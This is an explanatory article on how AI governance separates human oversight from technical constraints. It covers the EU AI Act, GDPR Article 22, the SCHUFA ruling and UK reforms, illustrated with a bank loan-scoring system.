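# Human oversight as a separate requirement from technical constraints in AI governance

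## What is the difference between human oversight and a technical constraint?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who have the information, competence, time and authority to intervene effectively. A technical constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour that software or hardware applies automatically, such as a spending cap or a blocked tool. Laws and governance frameworks for AI commonly require both, and the European Union's AI Act devotes Article 14 to human oversight. The two serve different purposes, and an organisation can have either without the other. People easily confuse them because overseers do much of their work through software, and the software's limits are themselves written by people.

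Suppose a bank uses an automated system to decide on personal loans. The software never pays out more than €50,000, whatever the application contains. For smaller loans, it calculates a credit score and refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. A loan officer can review a refusal and reverse it.

The €50,000 cap is a technical constraint, specifically a runtime guardrail, which acts while the system is running. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), such a guardrail can allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action. Other technical constraints are built in before the system runs. If the bank's engineers never give the loan system access to business accounts, it cannot lend to a business by mistake, and no check is needed at the moment of decision. Both kinds apply consistently. The cap is the same for the ten-thousandth application of the night as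 for the first. It also binds the loan officer, who cannot lend €60,000 however good the applicant's reasons.

Deciding whether €50,000 is the right cap is a matter for risk management, the continuing process of identifying, assessing and reducing risks and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes this process for card lenders in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual whose text dates from 2007. Managers weigh the revenue from approving more applicants against the cost of more bad accounts, and set the cut-off score to match the risk they will accept. They also have to review the cut-off, because it predicts less well as the economy and the customers change. Risk management covers the whole portfolio, which no single rule or loan officer does, but it needs rules and officers to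 stop any particular loan.

Suppose an applicant has a low score because of four missed payments during a hospital stay, but has since gone back to work and cleared the arrears. The officer reads the file, checks the employer's letter and reverses the refusal. The Open Risk Manual, a reference work on credit risk, calls this a low-side override, which means accepting a risk that the automated system rejected. The officer has used a fact for which the scoring model may have no field, and no adjustment to the cap would have had the same effect.

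The officer was partly exercising ethical judgement, which means deciding what ought to be done when rules conflict, don't cover the case or give an unjust result. Oversight and ethical judgement overlap, but either can occur without the other. An officer who notices that the software has read an annual salary as a monthly one is overseeing the system, and can correct the error without ethical judgement. A committee that debates whether the bank should ever count arrears from a hospital stay is exercising ethical judgement, though it may not be supervising any running system.

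The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that overrides widen access to credit, but that their use could amount to unlawful discrimination. It also says that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policy. Risk management therefore covers the officer's decisions too, and the FDIC expects managers to review how overrides perform.

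Borrowers in the EU now have a right to some of this. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) entitles the consumer to obtain an explanation, express their own point of view and request a review of the decision. A lender could not meet this duty by setting a better cap. Member states have had to apply the directive's rules since 20 November 2026, according to the timetable in Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

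### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI usually describe a person's role by their position relative to the decision loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common version, in which a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It treats being in the loop as the strongest and slowest form of control.

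In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role rather than by position. Their test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no decision, the person is in the loop, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate that must open before the process can finish. If the process still produces its decision, but the person could have prevented, modified or overridden it, the person is on the loop. They compare this person to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs without it.

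Human oversight and technical constraints differ in kind, but scales of automation tend to hide this. Baum and Laux point to a well-known ten-level scale from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. If the person has left the room, the computer can't act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though the two levels look only a small step apart in autonomy.

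In the loan example, the officer is on the loop for refusals because a refusal stands unless somebody intervenes. Some banks also give an additional judgemental review to applicants whose scores fall within certain ranges, which the FDIC calls cut-off bands. If the bank can't issue a decision on these applicants until the officer makes one, the officer is in the loop for them. The same officer's role can therefore depend on the applicant's score.

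Two borderline cases help clarify the definitions. A mandatory signature is a gate even if people give it routinely, because nothing takes effect without it. A person who watches a system closely and decides not to intervene has made no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux do not consider such watching pointless, because the person would have intervened if the output had been defective.

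### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight by people on the loop, based on when they act. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews what the system has done, for instance through daily logs or weekly audits, and corrects how it will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do and revises them based on experience.

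Oversight can be synchronous even with a delay, as when the bank holds each day's refusals overnight so that the officer can look through them before the letters go out. An officer who reverses a refusal a week after the letter has gone fits the taxonomy less neatly. The intervention comes too late to be synchronous, but it changes one past decision, whereas the taxonomy's asynchronous reviewer changes the system's future behaviour. It is surely still oversight, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) expressly includes the reversal of faulty decisions.

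Baum and Laux illustrate the modes with a partly autonomous car. The car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. It chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can overrule it, so for routing the driver is on the loop and the oversight is synchronous. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so even an attentive driver does not oversee it in real time. However, a person who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or the distance at which they trigger, perhaps within a range set by law, exercises anticipatory oversight of the braking. One driver may hold all of these roles during a single journey, so it makes little sense to ask whether a car has a human in the loop without specifying the decision.

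Baum and Laux set conditions to keep anticipatory oversight from becoming another name for design, since every engineer who designs a product constrains what it will later do. The person must be acting on a live decision process, during the system's working life, and with a particular setting in view. Above all, the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. For example, a car's braking threshold is a means of oversight if a fleet operator reviews it against incident reports every quarter, but it is design if nobody can revisit it after the car leaves the factory.

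The anticipatory overseer judges whether the range of permitted decisions is right, while the other two judge whether a given decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain workable for AI agents, systems that plan and take actions through software tools, which act too fast for the other two forms. Whether it is enough for agents is a separate and harder question. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a field study of a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) divide oversight in much the same way, into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and "steering", which means shaping an agent's task, permissions and working conditions before it starts.

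### Why a position is not yet oversight

A gate or a switch describes where a person acts in a process, but not whether their involvement does any good. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations consciously, and to intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. They conclude, contrary to ordinary usage, that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. Someone whose action the process needs in order to run is part of the process and does not supervise it in that capacity. For example, a clerk who must click "approve" on every loan, and does so without reading, is in the loop but provides no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same position, holding that a gate which people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

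This may seem too strict, since an officer who reads every file in the borderline band and turns down the bad ones plainly reduces risk. Baum and Laux can accommodate the case by saying that the officer is both decision-maker and overseer, and they accept that people often hold both roles. They worry about how this affects judgement, because running a process makes a person familiar with it but may reduce their critical distance. Long use of a system can have a similar effect. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to perceive danger as the system's models represent it, and so have a less independent view from which to correct it.

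One remedy is to give some of the oversight to people other than the AI tool's users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer from an oversight layer and illustrates them with brain scans. In the task layer, radiologists or emergency clinicians use an AI tool to look for bleeding and make the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's accuracy.

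The strictness also affects how one reads the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux read that wording as a demand for a human in the loop, which a perfunctory gate might satisfy. Regulators have been stricter. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. In practice, therefore, the two laws differ less than their wording suggests.

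Sterz and colleagues name four conditions an overseer must meet besides holding the position. Causal power means that the person can really change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. The other two are self-control, which includes being able to keep their attention on the job, and intentions that fit the role. A loan officer might have a working override button and a full explanation of each score, and still fail as an overseer because they are thinking only about clearing the queue. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) also makes oversight depend on recognising that a case calls for ethical judgement. An officer who mistakes the hospital arrears for ordinary arrears would see no reason to use the button.

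An organisation can assign a person to oversee a system without giving them real authority over it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives an example from British schools. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS also notes that even operators who have the power to override a recommendation may leave it alone because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

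### A line between functions

Human oversight also relies on technical devices, so a system's parts cannot be sorted into human ones that provide oversight and technical ones that impose constraints. A stop button is made of circuits and code, but it does not limit the machine until a person presses it. It is meant to give an overseer causal power, but oversight requires more than that. As Passi and Singh observe of the pause buttons on AI agents, the user also has to be able to tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

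The loan cap is also hard to classify, because people set it. If a credit committee chose the €50,000 figure and reviews it against losses every quarter, the committee is exercising anticipatory oversight. But when the software automatically refuses an application, nobody is exercising judgment, so the refusal is a technical constraint even though it applies the figure the committee chose.

Human oversight and technical constraints meet most closely in an approval gate, a technical constraint that holds an action until a person approves it. Koch describes a purchasing agent that needs human approval for any order above €5,000. After approval, the log contains an approval token, the requester's identity and a timestamp. The log can be complete even if the approver never read the purchase order, because the gate can require a person's decision but can't ensure that the decision is a considered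 one. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) accordingly treat human approval as an action that a governance mechanism can invoke, not as a mechanism in its own right. But they also hold that a reviewer who sees what the agent has done so far can exercise judgement that "no policy function can replicate".

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides supervision into control and oversight, mainly by timing and organisational level. Control is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to do better. Under this division, a person who watches a live system and steps in to prevent a failure is largely exercising control, whereas Baum and Laux treat the same person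 as the classic human on the loop.

The scheme is useful, particularly for documenting who does what and when, but it depends on how a manager describes the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line and a human quality inspector. A manager can describe these as two things, one of which oversees the other, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management and add that it can affect how the organisation runs the system. A distinction based on function depends less on the manager's description, because under either one the inspector, not the machinery, decides which products are faulty.

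## How does the EU AI Act separate the two?

The EU listed human oversight and technical safety as separate requirements before it had any law on AI. In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements for AI systems. Under "human agency and oversight", a system should help people make informed decisions and remain under proper oversight, with humans in the loop, on the loop or "in command". Under "technical robustness and safety", it should be secure, accurate and reliable, and have a fallback plan.

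The 2019 guidelines were voluntary. Recital 27, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, cites them and again defines oversight and robustness separately. The Act makes both binding for high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its main safety and rights requirements. Article 14 covers oversight, and Article 15 covers robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The guidelines' fallback plan appears in Article 15 as "backup or fail-safe plans". Article 9 adds risk management, which was not one of the guidelines' seven requirements.

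Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do. It does not use terms such as "human in the loop", and it specifies the overseer's position in the process only for one kind of biometric system.

The bank's loan software from the previous section would be a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I or because of a use listed in Annex III, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example. If a software company developed the system and the bank uses it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own software and puts it into service under its own name is both, and has both sets of duties.

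### Three requirements for one product

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes account of what it learns once the system is on the market. The provider must then, in this order, eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add mitigation and controls where appropriate for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

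The loan software might read an annual salary as a monthly one. To reduce this risk, the company could redesign the form so that applicants have to choose the period, add a runtime guardrail that refuses to score any application with an improbable income, and warn lenders in the instructions about the kinds of payslip that cause trouble. Some residual risk will remain, and it must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 gives no figure for what is acceptable, so somebody has to make that judgement and be able to defend it.

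Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If the bank allows its officers ninety seconds per file, applicants will suffer from the resulting mistakes, but the software company can do little about it.

Article 15 concerns how well the system itself performs. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintain it over the system's life, and declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data for later decisions. For example, loan software that learns only from the loans it granted gets no evidence about the people it wrongly refused. The cybersecurity duties include protection against data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with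 the training data. Most of this work does not involve anyone reviewing individual decisions, but Article 15 is not purely technical, because it also calls for organisational measures against errors.

Article 14 is also a design requirement. The provider must build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 15 is meant to keep mistakes to a minimum, while Article 14 is meant to let someone notice and correct the mistakes that still occur. An automatic loan system with a very low error rate and no means of overriding it could satisfy Article 15 but would fail Article 14. A system with a poor scoring model would fail Article 15 even if it had an excellent review screen.

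### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the loan software.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the software company might supply | What still depends on the officer and the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Accuracy figures for different groups of applicants; an alert when refusals jump | Knowing what a normal week looks like, and following up the alert |
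| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning beside the score; a screen that hides the score until the officer has noted a first view | Forming an independent view |
| Interpret the output correctly | A list of the factors that lowered the score | Finding out that the missed payments date from a hospital stay |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override button that takes effect | Willingness to use it, and a manager who accepts the result |
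| Intervene in the operation or bring the system to a safe stop | A stop control that leaves pending applications intact | Authority to halt lending on a busy day |

Understanding and interpreting the system correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and overriding or stopping it corresponds to what they call causal power. Nothing in the Act's list corresponds to their requirement that the overseer's intentions fit the role.

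Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, is the hardest item for a provider to deal with because it concerns the overseer's own thinking. Article 14 stresses it for systems that supply information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, who is formally in charge but may add nothing in practice. The provider can display a warning but can't make the overseer heed it, and automation bias is hard to prove afterwards.

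The provider must *enable* people to do these things. It does not have to ensure that they do them, which would make little sense when the officer works for the bank. Article 14(4) also does not require someone to look at every output. A bank whose officers review a sample of refusals each evening might satisfy it, provided they can still reverse the wrong ones.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow the same list to apply to both a scoring tool and a surgical robot, but they make the requirements less certain. Article 14 does not specify how well an overseer must understand the system or how quickly the system must respond to a stop command. The EDPS warns that if regulators start from overly simple assumptions about how oversight works in practice, the resulting obligations may be unclear or not detailed enough. It adds that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume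 that a human operator will catch every anomaly, and so rely on the system too much.

### Two people for a biometric match

The exception on position is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These people are in the loop in Baum and Laux's terms, so the Act uses "oversight" more broadly than Baum and Laux do.

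Recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The two people who verify the match may belong to different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The recital suggests that automatically logging both verifications could be enough, so that the rule does not cause unnecessary delay. As with any approval gate, the log would not show how carefully either person checked the match.

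The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This large exception may affect some of the people who most need a second check, because a wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

Other safeguards remain when police use the technology after the event, for example on recorded footage. If they are searching for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to obtain authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. It must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decision is open to judicial review. Police don't need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They also may not make a decision that has adverse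 legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. These safeguards don't replace the two-person check, since a judge who authorises a search has not verified the match it produces.

### Could a provider comply by technical means alone?

Article 14(2) is the best evidence in the text that oversight is a separate requirement. It directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements include risk management (Article 9) and accuracy and robustness (Article 15). The drafters evidently expected some risk to remain after a provider had met them, and wanted people to deal with it.

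Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, but the overseer is still needed because an acceptable risk still produces some bad outcomes. The software might misjudge arrears from a hospital stay so rarely that the error is tolerable across 100,000 applications, but the applicant who had been in hospital would still be wrongly refused. Article 14(2) also isn't limited, as Article 9 is, to risks that the provider can reduce through design or information.

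Other parts of the Act separate the two less clearly. Under Article 14(3), the provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Recital 73 goes further and includes among oversight measures, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The bank's €50,000 cap fits that description, so the recital treats at least some technical constraints as human oversight measures.

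Article 9(4) also requires providers to consider how the requirements interact. A provider may therefore count on the overseer when deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable. This is reasonable, but the risk assessment then depends partly on predicting how people the provider does not employ will act. Article 9(5) reflects this difficulty by requiring the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer.

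A provider could therefore comply with Article 14 by building all its oversight measures into the product, but technical constraints alone would not be enough. The measures must enable people to understand the system, disregard its output and stop it, and a spending cap does none of these things. Recital 73, which helps to interpret the Act but creates no duties, does not treat constraints as sufficient either. The sentence that calls for them also calls for a system that responds to its human operator, and for overseers with the competence, training and authority to do the job. The Act therefore separates oversight from technical safety by purpose, and the same software can serve both.

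### What the deployer must add

The human part of the arrangement comes from Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This duty applies however the provider has divided its measures under Article 14(3). Even if the software company builds every oversight measure into the product, the bank must still assign people to oversee it.

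Article 26's four conditions (competence, training, authority and support) rule out some familiar arrangements. A junior officer whose manager forbids using the override button lacks authority. An officer who has never learned what the score measures lacks training, and probably competence. The list does not include time, although an officer with ninety seconds per file can hardly oversee anything. Time would have to count as part of "support", which the article does not define.

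Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions call for a review of borderline refusals, for example, the bank can decide whether branch staff or a central team should do it.

The deployer must also monitor the system according to the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. An officer who notices a suspicious pattern of refusals therefore needs a way to reach someone who can switch the system off, because reversing individual decisions won't be enough.

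If EU financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets the general monitoring duty by complying with those rules. Article 26 makes no similar provision for the duty to assign competent people.

A 2026 amendment sharpened the contrast between general staff training and the competence of overseers. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and explicitly does not require anyone to guarantee a particular level in any individual. It did not change Article 26(2), which covers the competence of overseers. A bank may therefore employ some staff with a weak grasp of AI, but it can't assign them to oversee its loan software.

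### Does a human decision-maker change the classification?

The Act's wording gives little support to the idea that a provider can avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. Article 14(4) expressly deals with high-risk systems that only inform or advise human decision-makers, and Article 26(11) refers to Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people. Removing a system from the high-risk class because it had a human overseer would also be self-defeating, since it would remove the legal duty to provide for that overseer.

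A limited exemption covers systems that fall within an Annex III use but pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its assessment that a system qualifies before putting it on the market, and under recital 22 of the amending regulation, national authorities should be able to request that assessment. A person's role in the decision may still affect whether the system qualifies, because a tool that barely influences a decision poses less risk than one that effectively makes it. However, an authority can infer little about the tool's influence from the fact that a person signs the decision.

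The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, human involvement is one of the criteria that the guidelines clarify for classification generally. The Commission also does not consider it sufficient for a provider to exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service to avoid that classification if its examples or marketing promote those uses.

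The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements.

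### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the bank's credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The wording of the four articles did not change.

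Accounts of the amendment give different dates for its adoption because the process had several steps. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date listed in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

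Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a particular type and model on the market before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption. An older credit-scoring product could therefore remain in use for years after December 2027 without its provider having any duty to design it for oversight. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

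The amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements, including those on oversight, to the EU's machinery rules. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council also kept oversight distinct in the amendment's new Article 2(13). It lets the Commission limit particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for Annex I products if another EU product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The comparison is with "the requirement or obligation concerned", so strict robustness rules in another law would not obviously justify dropping the oversight requirement. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the deployer's duty to assign capable people would remain even if the provider's design duty were narrowed.

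A new Article 42(3) similarly allows compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not with Article 14.

The amendment also contains a rule that relies mainly on technical constraints. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as those that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Examples in recital 12 include refusal training, output filters and runtime guardrails. Nobody has to supervise individual outputs, though a provider must be able to correct misuse that people report. Lawmakers wanted to prevent all such material, whereas a loan refusal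 may be right for one applicant and wrong for another.

### Standards for oversight

Article 14 leaves much of the practical detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations develop at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

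The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. They also cited delays in other guidance, in the appointment of national authorities, and in common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards. In the amendment, they ask the Commission to ensure that supporting measures are in place in good time, and to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and other product laws together.

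*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests that auditors can check accuracy, cybersecurity and documentation against defined standards and thresholds, but that effective oversight is harder to assess with traditional compliance testing. The Act reflects this difference, since Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, while Article 14 has no equivalent paragraph for oversight.

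A missing standard on human oversight could prevent some manufacturers from assessing their own products. Some Annex I product laws allow self-assessment, without an outside body, if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in the Act's section on high-risk systems. Standards on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity would not be enough without one that covers human oversight.

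## Do other laws and frameworks draw the same line?

Most do, although they give people very different roles. Data protection law lets an individual insist that a person review an automated decision. Singapore's framework for AI agents treats human accountability and technical controls as separate dimensions. US military policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force as well as tested software. The separation is weakest in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, whose list of controls has no heading for human oversight.

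### The right to a human under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

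Human involvement therefore matters at two points. If a loan officer plays a real part in the original decision, Article 22 does not apply. If the software refuses the application by itself, the bank needs one of the exceptions and will usually have to make an officer available to any applicant who asks. For the bank in the earlier sections, the applicant's score determines which case applies.

Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a reviewer requested by an applicant needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. An officer who only checked that the software had applied the cut-off correctly would not meet this standard, because they would also have to consider the hospital stay and the employer's letter.

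The GDPR's technical duties are in other articles. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, and Article 32 requires appropriate security. Recital 71 adds that organisations should use sound statistical methods and take measures to minimise errors. A bank that does all this still can't refuse a request for human intervention on the ground that its model is accurate. The GDPR therefore separates the human duty from the technical ones, but mainly through a right that individuals must choose to use, whereas the AI Act requires oversight whether or not anyone asks for it.

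### When a score is already a decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice largely ruled out one argument a lender could make in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), that Article 22 never applies to a credit score because the score is only information and a person at the bank makes the decision.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether a person will repay. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions. The applicant complained to the regional data protection authority, which took no further action, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

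The Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have left a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22, and the bank would usually be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant does not object.

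The Court's test is how strongly the score influences the decision, regardless of who issues it. According to the Wiesbaden court, lenders refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. A loan officer in such a process formally makes the decision but changes very little. The Court did not say how often officers would have to depart from the score before a lender no longer drew strongly on it, but a lender whose officers approved a third of low-scoring applicants would have a much better argument than the lenders in *SCHUFA*.

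*SCHUFA* also places the duty on a company that has no contact with the applicant. A scoring agency has no loan officers and may never see the bank's file on the applicant, so it is not well placed to offer a useful human review. It can correct wrong data or recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan.

### The EU's proposed rewrite

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendment already in force, would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. In a position paper, the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

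The exceptions and the right to human intervention would have stayed much the same. The main practical change concerned contracts. At present, one can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a person could have made the same decision. Since loan officers can approve loans without software, a strict reading could prevent lenders from ever using the contract exception to justify automated lending. The Commission wanted Article 22 to state that it makes no difference whether a person could have made the decision.

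Member states preferred the older structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and moves the point about contracts into recital 38. In the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the compromise text of 21 May, the recital adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. Barczentewicz (2026) observes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that returning to the older wording preserves the Court of Justice's approach in *SCHUFA*. He criticises the compromise as a whole, partly because it leaves the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, to specify the criteria for these decisions.

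None of this is law yet. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They had not begun by 23 November (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). The responsible commissioner hoped Parliament would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to one of its members expected delays. Until the institutions agree, the original Article 22 applies.

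### The UK's turn towards safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Article 22 was nearly identical to the EU's until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy).

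A UK bank no longer has to show that automating a decision is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. It can usually rely on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. But for every significant decision that is solely automated, Article 22C requires the bank to give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In one respect this is broader than the EU rule, which leaves the safeguards to other legislation when a law authorises the decision.

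The old restrictions still apply to special category data, which include information about health, ethnicity and religion. Slaughter and May contrast them with the more relaxed rules for other data. If the bank's software assesses the applicant with the missed payments using only the dates of the payments, the relaxed rules apply. If the bank adds a field for hospital stays, it is using health data and can no longer automate the decision without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. The bank might find it easier to leave that part of the case to an officer.

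The rules apply only to solely automated decisions, which Article 22A defines as those with no "meaningful human involvement". It also requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance on the new articles, adopts the same test. In the sequence Wiggin set out, an organisation asks first whether its system is making a decision about a person, then whether the decision is significant, and finally whether anyone was meaningfully involved. The ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", so calling an outcome a score or ranking may not exempt a company from the rules.

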